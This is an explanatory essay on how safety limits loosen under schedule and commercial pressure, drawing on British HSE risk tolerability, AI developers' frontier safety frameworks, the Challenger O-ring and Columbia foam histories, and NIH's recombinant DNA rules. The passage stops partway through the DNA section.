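# How safety thresholds shift when a technology is treated as inevitable

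## What a safety threshold is and the ways it can move

A safety threshold is a stated limit on risk, exposure, damage or capability that should trigger a defined response when crossed. A regulator may cap a worker's annual radiation dose, an engineer may set the amount of wear at which a part needs replacing, and a government may order a driller to stop after an earthquake of a certain size. Since 2023, artificial intelligence (AI) companies have written similar limits for their most capable systems, which the industry calls frontier models.

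People set these limits in advance because the moment of decision is a bad time to set them. By then there is a launch date, the money is spent, and anyone who wants to stop has to prove the danger from incomplete data. If a limit already exists and a measurement crosses it, those who want to carry on have to explain why instead.

People also change limits after setting them, sometimes because research shows that the danger was smaller than they feared, and sometimes because keeping the limit has become expensive. Outsiders can find it hard to tell these reasons apart, especially when the people in charge have come to see the technology's arrival as certain.

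### How much risk is acceptable

Every threshold rests on a judgement about acceptable risk, the level of risk that a decision-maker agrees to bear given the alternatives it considers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has explained its judgements at unusual length. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts the criteria in use into three pure types and criticises each.

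- A fixed limit protects everyone equally: above it the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits. In practice it often rests on worst-case assumptions, which overstate the danger and impose needless costs.
- Weighing cost against benefit avoids that waste but sets no ceiling, so a large enough benefit could justify any risk at all.
- Requiring the best available technology ignores cost. HSE's example was a furniture maker who would have to keep the workshop as clean as a medicines factory.

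HSE's tolerability of risk framework combines them by dividing risks into three regions. HSE would rule out an activity in the top, unacceptable region unless someone can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. The bottom, broadly acceptable region contains risks that most people ignore. A risk in the middle region is tolerable only if the firm responsible has made it "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE says the key court case on that phrase is Edwards v. The National Coal Board, which depended on whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the measures needed to remove it, with cost counting for less as the risk grows.

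The numbers that divide the regions come largely from a different method, comparing risks with those people already bear. HSE worked them out in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992).

| Annual risk of death to one person | Use in the British scheme | What HSE based it on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers | The most that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted, such as roofers or miners at the coalface |
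| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for a member of the public near a large industrial plant | A tenth of the workers' limit, and about the average risk of dying in traffic |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear power stations | A proposal from the Hinkley Point inquiry, which HSE thought new stations could broadly achieve |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Top of the broadly acceptable region | About the risk of electrocution at home |

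HSE applies a separate criterion to accidents that could kill many people at once. It regards an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 people or more as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure also draws on a precedent, a study of the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers had judged the risk from those plants only just tolerable after improvements.

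HSE distinguished a "tolerable" risk, which people live with for some benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible, from an "acceptable" one, which they take more or less as it is. HSE also called its figures guidelines and conceded that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in British construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the upper limit for workers. Most of the pressure to improve comes from the duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable, and very little comes from the limits.

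One weakness of limits based on comparison is that the things compared can change. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates British reactors, turned the one-in-a-million figure into a radiation target by assuming that harm rises in proportion to dose, with a 5 per cent chance of death per sievert (the unit of dose). Dividing one in a million by 5 per cent gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which set out this calculation, called the result overly conservative. The Taskforce also pointed to a revision in 2006, when regulators lowered the dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although by ONR's own account estimates of the risk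 had not changed significantly. Nothing in this method prevents regulators from raising a limit if average doses rise.

### How a frontier safety framework is built

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The developer first sets a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which it promises stronger protection. Anthropic, for example, set one at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer then tests its models for signs of that ability, usually before release and sometimes during training. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add safeguards against misuse, theft or unauthorised behaviour of the model, such as filters, monitoring and security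 controls. It then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. The policy also covers what happens if the safeguards are not in place. The strictest consequence is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release until they are. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading developers, calls this an "if-then" structure and recommends it for dangers that have not yet appeared.

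Not every developer has adopted every component. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that helped to originate the idea, compared the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. It found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve had provisions for updating the framework itself.

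These frameworks generally lack a figure like HSE's one in a thousand. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), capability thresholds serve as a proxy for risk without specifying its likelihood or severity. METR had already noted, in the March 2025 edition of its comparison, that there was no consensus on what an "acceptable level" of risk would be. Joe Collman and his co-authors Rogero and Brewer regard this as a serious failing in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long been sceptical of the developers' plans. They examined five frameworks and found that none stated how much residual risk the developer would accept. They added that a test can show only that a model is at least as capable as its result indicates, because a weak result may mean that the testers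 failed to draw the ability out.

The case for leaving out a numerical risk limit is practical. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) agrees that limiting risk directly is more principled, but argues that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to run a company by such a limit. It recommends that developers set a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions. Collman et al. would reply that mature industries put a number on their uncertainty even when the number is a guess. HSE's practice gives that reply some support, since it published nuclear figures that it called "unavoidably broad estimates". If a developer rewrites a capability threshold and has never stated the risk behind it, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the company now accepts more danger or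 has only described the same danger better.

AI developers have been setting their own limits, even though their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, wrote that the trade-off between risk and benefit requires public discussion. Koessler and colleagues called regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds, and HSE held that final judgements about tolerable risk belong to the people who have to bear it, not to experts alone.

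### Five ways a limit can loosen

Suppose that a town council closes an old bridge whenever the river gauge reads three metres. It could loosen that rule in five ways.

1. The line moves: the council raises the closing level to three and a half metres.
2. The consequence softens: at three metres the council puts up a warning sign and leaves the bridge open.
3. The test changes: the council uses the day's average reading where it used to take the highest.
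4. The council adds exceptions: buses may cross at any level.
5. The comparison baseline changes: at three metres the council closes the bridge only if crossing it is more dangerous than the flooded road that drivers would take otherwise.

Only the first of these changes the three-metre figure, so a resident who checks only that figure will miss the other four. Similarly, a developer can keep the wording of a capability threshold in its frontier safety framework while replacing a hard test with an easier one, or a promise to halt with a promise to review.

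A change of baseline is particularly easy to overlook because it can happen without anyone editing the framework. Some developers compare a new model with the tools people had in a fixed year, which keeps the standard where it was. Others consider marginal risk, the harm one actor adds to what would happen anyway. Under that approach, a model that would have crossed the line in 2023 may pass three years later because similar models are already on the market.

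### Telling drift from revision

Loosening a limit may well improve it. People often set the first limit for a new technology when they know least about it, so they leave a wide margin. If later evidence shows that the margin was too wide, keeping it wastes money and may allow deaths that the technology could have prevented. HSE included a review stage in its procedure for this reason, and listed new knowledge, advances in technology and shifts in public concern as grounds for changing an earlier decision.

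Threshold drift is the loosening of a limit, the consequence of crossing it, or the way it is measured, without new evidence that the danger is smaller. It can happen in one deliberate step or through many small ones, as in what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance, where an organisation gradually comes to accept what its own standard once counted as a fault. Four questions help distinguish drift from an ordinary revision.

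1. Was there new evidence about the danger? Evidence about cost, or about what competitors are doing, does not count here, however relevant it may be to the decision.
2. Did the change come as the limit was about to bind? A revision years before anyone reaches the line is less suspect than one made the week before a launch, though honest evidence can also arrive late.
3. Was it announced and explained? Outsiders cannot object to a change that they never hear about.
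4. Did anyone independent judge it? Those who gain from a looser limit are poorly placed to assess the case for it.

A threshold can stay at the same number while its consequence changes, as the current dispute over British nuclear targets illustrates. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce wanted ministers to define tolerable risk for the industry, taking into account society's demand for nuclear power. It also wanted regulators to presume, unless there were compelling reasons not to, that a risk in the broadly acceptable region is already as low as reasonably practicable. At present a firm must still make any reasonably practicable improvement, even when the risk is below one in a million. In March 2026 the UK government promised an expert panel that would consider such a presumption, but not changes to HSE's framework or its indicative numbers. If the presumption is adopted, firms will usually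 not have to reduce risks that are already in the broadly acceptable region.

The Taskforce's case looks weak on evidence because it relied mainly on cost, practice abroad and the benefits of nuclear power, with scientific doubts about very low doses as secondary support. But the 2006 tightening wasn't based on new risk estimates either, so reversing it would be hard to call drift. The timing invites suspicion because the Taskforce wanted the review done quickly so that new plants could benefit. The process does well on openness. Its independence is more doubtful because, although the panel may be expert, the government that wants the reactors will be responsible for the definition. The work has also fallen behind schedule. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported an assessment by the Centre for British Progress that some clarifications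 of risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September.

The four questions omit one influence on a limit, which is whether the people applying it still think they can say no. Decision-makers treat deployment as settled when they no longer consider "do not deploy" an option, whether or not it still is one.

HSE's guidance suggests why that belief matters. In its nuclear document, HSE reasoned that a chance of about 1 in 1,000 a year might be the most society would tolerate for a major hazard it has little choice but to accept, and that society could reasonably demand a lower chance where it has some choice, as with nuclear power. HSE reasons similarly about housing near chemical works. It advises against most new developments where the annual risk of death exceeds 10 in a million, partly because refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs little compared with making existing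 ones safer.

A decision-maker who treats an unbuilt technology as if it already existed gives up that stricter standard, even though the danger has not changed. This weakens fixed limits the most, because they work only by requiring people to stop. Once stopping is no longer an option, people can only discuss how much to spend on precautions.

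## The space shuttle: how damage to a seal became acceptable

The space shuttle was a partly reusable spacecraft that the American space agency, NASA, flew from 1981 to 2011. Two solid-fuel boosters provided most of its thrust at launch. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters in segments. Workers in Florida stacked the segments and sealed the joints between them with rubber O-rings. On 28 January 1986, one of these joints leaked on the shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people on board died.

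The safety threshold for the joints was that hot gas from the burning fuel should never reach the rings. By the day of the accident, NASA and Thiokol had been accepting damaged rings for years. In its 1986 report, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, traced how this happened. The report includes test results, memos and sworn testimony, so readers can compare what engineers had measured at each step with what managers then decided.

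### A limit of zero

Each joint had a primary O-ring, a secondary one behind it as a backup, and putty in front to keep the heat away. When the fuel ignited, the rising pressure would push the primary ring into the gap between the metal parts and seal it within a fraction of a second. NASA required most shuttle systems to be "fail-safe", meaning the crew could still end the mission safely after a failure. The joint met that rule only because it had a second ring.

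In 1977 Thiokol filled a booster casing with water at about one and a half times normal pressure. The metal parts of the joint bent apart by up to 0.052 inches, although the design calculations had predicted that they would close up. A gap that wide could leave the secondary ring with nothing to press against. Thiokol's engineers did not expect this to cause serious trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, disagreed and wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted two more memos for his branch chief to sign, and the Commission found no reply to either. In November 1980 NASA rated the joint Criticality 1R, where R meant redundant. NASA wrote in the same document that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the pressure had passed about 40 per cent of its maximum.

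### From the first erosion to the launch constraint

The first damage in flight occurred on the shuttle's second mission, in November 1981. Hot gas eroded 0.053 inches (1.3 millimetres) of a primary ring that was a little over a quarter of an inch thick. No later flight brought back deeper erosion in a field joint (a joint between segments). Yet nobody raised the damage at the next Flight Readiness Review, the series of formal meetings where NASA cleared a shuttle to fly.

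During 1982 new tests persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the secondary ring. In December they changed the joint's rating from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1, which meant that its failure alone could destroy the shuttle. This was an honest correction, but it meant the joint no longer met the fail-safe rule. On 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth mission, NASA waived the rule for the joint. Two shuttle managers told the Commission that the purpose was to let that mission fly, while the official who signed the waiver denied any connection. Either way, NASA made the exception after new evidence showed that the danger was greater than it had thought. Many managers still assumed that the secondary ring would work in all but extreme cases.

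After two rings eroded on a single flight in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. A laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, and NASA cleared the next mission on that basis. In effect, the limit had moved from zero to 0.090 inches, with a margin of about 5 per cent. Later tests widened the margin by showing that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing. This evidence is the best argument for calling the change a revision, but it showed only that a damaged ring could hold. It left unexplained why the gas was reaching the rings, and why it did so on only some flights.

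NASA and Thiokol knew part of the cause. Before each launch, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check for leaks. The air could blow holes in the putty, and at ignition hot gas shot through them. At low test pressures the putty could hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the pressure in stages. On the joints at the booster's nozzle, the share of flights with ring damage rose from 12 per cent to 56 per cent after the first increase and to 88 per cent after the second.

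Two flights in 1985 went beyond what the calculations had covered. On 24 January a shuttle took off after record cold in Florida, with its joints at 53°F (12°C). Gas blew past the primary rings in two field joints before they sealed, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this more likely and that it could happen again, but judged the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable". Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed ring springs back when the metal around it moves away. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

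In June, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from a flight in April. The primary ring had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had never sealed. The secondary ring had lost 0.032 inches and held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded by imposing a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, the shuttle could not fly until someone resolved the problem or showed that it would not recur on the coming flight. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

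Mulloy's reason was that he believed the old leak test had missed a ring that could never have sealed, and that the higher pressure would catch any others. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, objected at a hearing that if the erosion calculation had failed for the nozzle joint, nobody should have trusted it for the field joints either. Asked what a constraint meant, Mulloy said that he had to present data at each review showing that the latest damage was within previous experience. It was still called a constraint, but it now led to a discussion instead of a halt. The two top levels of shuttle management did not know that the constraint existed.

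In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the erosion problem in its tracking system, although a team was still looking for a fix. When the Commission asked the engineer Brian Russell why he had proposed this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall staff recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy later called the entry an error.

### The night before the launch

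The forecast for 28 January was well below freezing. On the evening of the 27th, Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida and recommended against launching with the rings colder than 53°F. Even these engineers, who opposed the launch, set their limit at the temperature of the coldest flight a shuttle had already survived, rather than deriving it from tests. That flight also had the worst leakage past a field joint's primary ring.

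Mulloy's objections had some basis. NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature, and Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. Soot had passed a ring on a flight at 75°F, and rings in a test device had sealed at 30°F. When someone asked Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest for a delay, to quantify his concern, he said he could not. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, pointed out that NASA had supposedly qualified the motor only down to 40°F. Mulloy replied that this referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because that much propellant cools slowly and could stay within the limit while the rubber seals froze.

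Better evidence was available that night than anyone used. The managers looked only at flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern by temperature. The Commission later included the undamaged flights and counted damage on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300. Temperature may not explain the whole difference, because all four cold flights had also had the high-pressure leak test. But the Commission's flight table lists eleven warmer flights with the same test, and only two of them had damage in a field joint.

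George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague repeated their objections. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided to recommend the launch. Lund later told the Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," whereas at every earlier review Thiokol had been required to prove that it was ready.

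The officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument. The Commission found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference. The team that ran the countdown had no safety representative either. The joints were at about 31°F (−1°C) at launch.

### Why each review approved the next flight

Diane Vaughan spent years on the records of these decisions. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she describes a sequence that NASA and Thiokol repeated:

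1. Engineers find a signal of potential danger.
2. Officials formally acknowledge that the risk has risen.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. Officials formally accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

After the shuttle survived seal damage on one flight, engineers counted that damage as part of the experience they used to judge the next. They stopped using the original standard, which allowed no erosion.

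| Flight | What reviewers had accepted | What inspectors found | What reviewers accepted next |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | No erosion | 0.053 inches of erosion | The same design; nobody raised the damage |
| February 1984 | Occasional erosion | Erosion in two joints on one flight | Erosion up to a calculated 0.090 inches |
| January 1985 | Erosion of a ring that has sealed | Gas passing two primary rings, heat on a secondary ring | Gas passing a primary ring for a short time |
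| April 1985 | Gas passing a primary ring for a short time | A primary ring that never sealed, a secondary ring with erosion | Further flights, with a stronger leak test and repeated waivers |

In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why experienced people did not notice how far their standard for acceptable damage had shifted. The shuttle came back from every mission with faults of some kind, so one more did not alarm them. Flights with damage alternated with flights without it, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. The cold of January 1985 seemed too unusual to recur. As erosion became common, engineers began to take it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

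She calls this process the normalization of deviance. Unlike ordinary rule-breaking, it happens while people are following the rules. NASA's engineers documented the erosion, presented it for approval, and then believed they had done what safety required. Writers on AI have since used the idea to explain changes in developers' safety frameworks.

The reviews might still have caught the problem, since they were adversarial and had four levels. Vaughan attributes their failure to structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation divides its work can hide the seriousness of a problem from those who oversee it, even if nobody conceals anything. Senior reviewers depended on the booster project for both the data and the analysis. After the cold flight of January 1985, one review received an 18-page briefing that listed low temperature as a concern. The top-level review received a single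 chart that did not mention temperature and gave "redundancy" as one reason the risk was acceptable, although NASA had removed that word from the joint's rating more than two years earlier.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, published a more general model of drift in 1997. He pictured an organisation as moving within three boundaries. If it crosses the first, it goes bankrupt; if it crosses the second, its staff have more work than they can do; and if it crosses the third, accidents happen. Managers steer away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and workers steer away from the second by finding easier ways to do the job. Both push the organisation towards the third. People get constant warnings about money and workload, but they usually learn where the safety boundary is only by crossing it. Rasmussen therefore recommended making that boundary visible to the people working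 near it. His model explains the direction of the drift, which Vaughan's five steps do not, but her steps show how people can approach the boundary without feeling that they have moved.

### What 24 safe flights could prove

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman attacked the reasoning behind these approvals. Officials had claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests. Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. An engineer would say that the bridge had failed, because its design allowed for no cracks. He argued that the erosion showed that nobody understood the joint, so nobody could rule out three times as much on the next flight. He likened relying on past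 success to Russian roulette.

Feynman also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman thought the engineers were closer to the truth. About 1 in 25 earlier flights by solid-fuel rockets had failed (121 of nearly 2,900), and he doubted that even great care could bring the rate far below 1 in 100. NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

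The record of 24 flights without a loss gave hardly any reason to prefer the managers' estimate of the risk to the engineers', or the reverse. If every flight has the same independent chance *p* of ending in disaster, the probability of 24 safe flights is (1 − *p*)²⁴. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 12 per cent, so at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence the record was compatible with losing as many as one flight in eight or nine. NASA had a 79 per cent chance of seeing 24 safe flights if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, and was almost certain to see them if the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was right. To demonstrate the managers' figure with the same confidence, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss. The shuttle eventually flew 135 times, and two flights ended in disaster, a rate of about 1 in 68.

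This arithmetic treats each flight as a simple success or failure, but NASA also knew that rings had been damaged on flights that succeeded. Feynman argued that if a failure is reasonably likely, near misses will usually come first, and the damaged rings were near misses. Reviewers could have used the damage to estimate the danger, but they counted it as evidence of safety.

On 4 July 1982, the day the fourth mission ended, President Reagan announced that the programme's first priority was to make the shuttle "fully operational and cost-effective". NASA began to describe it as operational and planned for 24 flights a year by 1990, although by the calculation above, four safe flights are compatible with a loss rate as high as 53 per cent.

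An unexplained fault is reason enough to delay a test vehicle, but once a vehicle has customers and a timetable, the person who wants to wait has to justify the delay. Lund was in this situation on the night of the teleconference. The faster schedule also left less time to learn from each flight. The Commission found that NASA held Challenger's main readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. One of the field joints on that shuttle's boosters had an eroded ring, but inspectors didn't finish their work until four days after the review.

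Feynman found that standards had slipped for the main engines as well as the boosters. The original rule allowed an engine to run for only half as long as two samples had run without failing. After cracks appeared in turbine blades at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which removed the factor of two. Some people defended the new limit by counting only a complete fracture as a failure. For the flight software, a group independent of the programmers tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found at that stage as very serious. Feynman saw no sign of slipping standards there, although the agency and schedule were the same and managers had recently suggested cutting the tests to save money.

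### Foam and the loss of Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and damaged the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the history of the foam closely resembled that of the O-rings. The design specification did not allow for foam strikes, yet some foam may have come off on every mission. On about one in ten of the flights with usable images, foam had come off the same part of the tank as the piece that hit Columbia. NASA treated the resulting damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles as routine maintenance and budgeted for repairs. It also had a formal term, "in-family", for a fault that resembled earlier ones.

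In October 2002 a large piece of foam struck one of the boosters. Managers had classed earlier losses from the same part of the tank as in-flight anomalies, but they classed this one lower, as an "action" item. They set the deadline for a fix after the next launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight. NASA never tested what such a piece would do to the front edge of a wing. The Board linked the delay partly to the schedule, because managers were working towards a February 2004 launch date for a section of the International Space Station and had no time to spare.

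The Board disagreed with Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette in one respect, because players know that the gun may be loaded, whereas most NASA managers sincerely thought that the problem in front of them was minor. This supports Vaughan's account, but not independently, because according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter in which the Board compared the two accidents.

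### Culture or power

The sociologist Charles Perrow rejected Vaughan's explanation in the 1999 edition of his book *Normal Accidents* (first published in 1984). He thought that managers had used their power to overrule engineers who understood the danger, and that attributing this to culture obscured the use of power. The Rogers Commission's verdict was closer to Perrow's view. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission found that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell their superiors.

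Vaughan at first suspected something similar. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls expecting to find "amoral, calculating managers" and changing her mind when she read the original documents. She argues that the schedule still mattered, because political and budget pressure had turned NASA's technical culture into a "culture of production", in which cost and deadlines shaped what engineers and managers thought was worth a delay. They could give up safety to save time without consciously choosing to. As evidence, she points out that NASA stopped flying to fix faults that it saw as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. If managers had simply put the schedule first, they would have flown with those faults too.

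Each explanation fits part of the story better. Perrow's is stronger for the night before the Challenger launch, when engineers opposed launching and four managers decided without them. It may also partly explain the 1983 waiver, if the two officials who tied the waiver to the next launch were right. But the Commission found no sign that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the Challenger launch, and for most of the preceding years managers had no engineering revolt to suppress. Boisjoly himself testified that test results had given him a basis for continuing to fly under normal conditions. In the foam case, the Board found no series of increasingly worried memos like the one the booster engineers had left.

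The disagreement affects what a safety system should contain. If Thiokol's engineers had held a veto, Challenger would not have launched on 28 January 1986. But it would probably have changed little in June 1984, when Marshall's staff told the same engineers that the joint needed design changes. The engineers discussed it and concluded that no change was mandatory.

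## Recombinant DNA: safety rules relaxed as evidence came in

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one cell, splice it into a carrier such as a plasmid (a small loop of DNA found in bacteria) and put the carrier into a bacterium. The bacterium then copied the foreign gene every time it divided. Within a decade, bacteria were making human insulin. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funded most of this research, issued strict safety rules for it in 1976 and had lifted them for most experiments by 1981. Unlike NASA, which accepted more and more damage to a joint without learning why it occurred, NIH could cite studies of the danger itself, although critics argued that those studies covered only part of it.

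### From one experiment to a moratorium

The worry began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing in 1971. He planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the hybrid into the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*). Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned to object that *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Berg asked other scientists for their views and postponed that part of the work, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who was the director of NIH when it issued its rules.

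A new enzyme soon made splicing much easier, and the National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee on the risks. In July 1974 the committee published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes they did not already carry. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. The committee feared that *E. coli* might pass the new DNA to other bacteria, and that viral DNA spread in this way might make cancer more common. It called this a "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and asked NIH to oversee experiments to evaluate it. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*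 records that they all observed the moratorium.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 to decide what should happen next. On the last morning they overwhelmingly backed a motion from the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." From then on, most of them treated the research as going ahead. They still ruled out some experiments, including any that used toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

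The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted the remaining experiments into four levels of risk, with matching precautions. It recommended starting with strict standards and revising them "upward or downward" with experience. It also listed open questions, such as how well laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory and whether foreign DNA would help them survive.

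People who studied infections already had some of the missing knowledge. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut bacteria, asked the panel behind the most detailed proposals which of its members had handled organisms that cause epidemics. The members admitted that probably none of them had enough experience. Anderson and a colleague also presented evidence that *E. coli* K-12, the strain most laboratories used, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for participants to absorb such points.

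### The rules of 1976

The NIH guidelines of June 1976 were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They applied only to scientists with NIH money, though other federal agencies soon adopted them. Every experiment had to combine two kinds of barrier (Singer, 1977, *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*).

Physical containment kept organisms inside the laboratory:

- P1 required the ordinary good practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory.
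- P2 added special procedures and safety cabinets for some operations.
- P3 also required air to flow into the laboratory from the rest of the building.
- P4 required an isolated facility, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

Biological containment relied on organisms that would survive poorly if they escaped. EK1 meant ordinary E. coli K-12 with an approved type of carrier for the foreign DNA. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacterium or the carrier until no more than about one in 100 million bacteria could maintain the foreign DNA outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 meant an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals.

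| Source of the DNA going into K-12 | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Monkeys, apes or humans | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Animal viruses | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals, or birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants that carry no disease or toxin | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

The levels for animals and plants applied to "shotgun" experiments, in which a scientist cut up all of an organism's DNA and might copy a harmful gene without knowing it. Scientists who started with a purified, harmless fragment could lower either physical or biological containment by one level. NIH banned experiments with the most dangerous microbes and toxins, as well as any release of recombinant organisms into the environment. By January 1977 no EK3 system existed and few laboratories met P4, so the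 requirements in the top row of the table were close to a ban too.

NIH admitted that the hazards were conjectural, so it set containment high and promised a review at least once a year. Before anyone could offer evidence for looser rules, it said that it would relax containment only when there was "substantial relevant information".

### The evidence for loosening them

Scientists wanted looser rules before they had much of that information. Fredrickson judged in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines needed revision within six months of appearing, and the NIH advisory committee began redrafting them in January 1977. In April the Stanford geneticist Charles Yanofsky (1977) complained to Fredrickson that most P1 and P2 work hardly differed from what geneticists had done for 30 years without producing a new disease.

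In June 1977 infection specialists and molecular biologists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what they knew about K-12. The strain came from a hospital patient in the 1920s and had been kept in laboratories ever since. It did not last long in the intestines of volunteers who swallowed it, and it had not become a dangerous pathogen even when researchers added genes that help other bacteria cause disease. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* reports that the experts agreed K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Much of this was already known but new to the rule-making process, because the molecular biologists who wrote the 1976 rules had not consulted enough people who studied infections. NIH published its proposed revision that September, eight months before the workshop's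 proceedings appeared in print.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, led a more direct test. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus, because its DNA alone can infect a mouse, and infected mice make detectable antibodies. Their team inserted the viral DNA into K-12, carried by plasmids in some experiments and by a virus that infects bacteria in others. They fed or injected mice with the bacteria, and also injected the carriers without the bacteria. Mice that received bacteria with a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected. Some injected preparations with two copies joined end to end did infect mice, but far less readily than polyoma itself.

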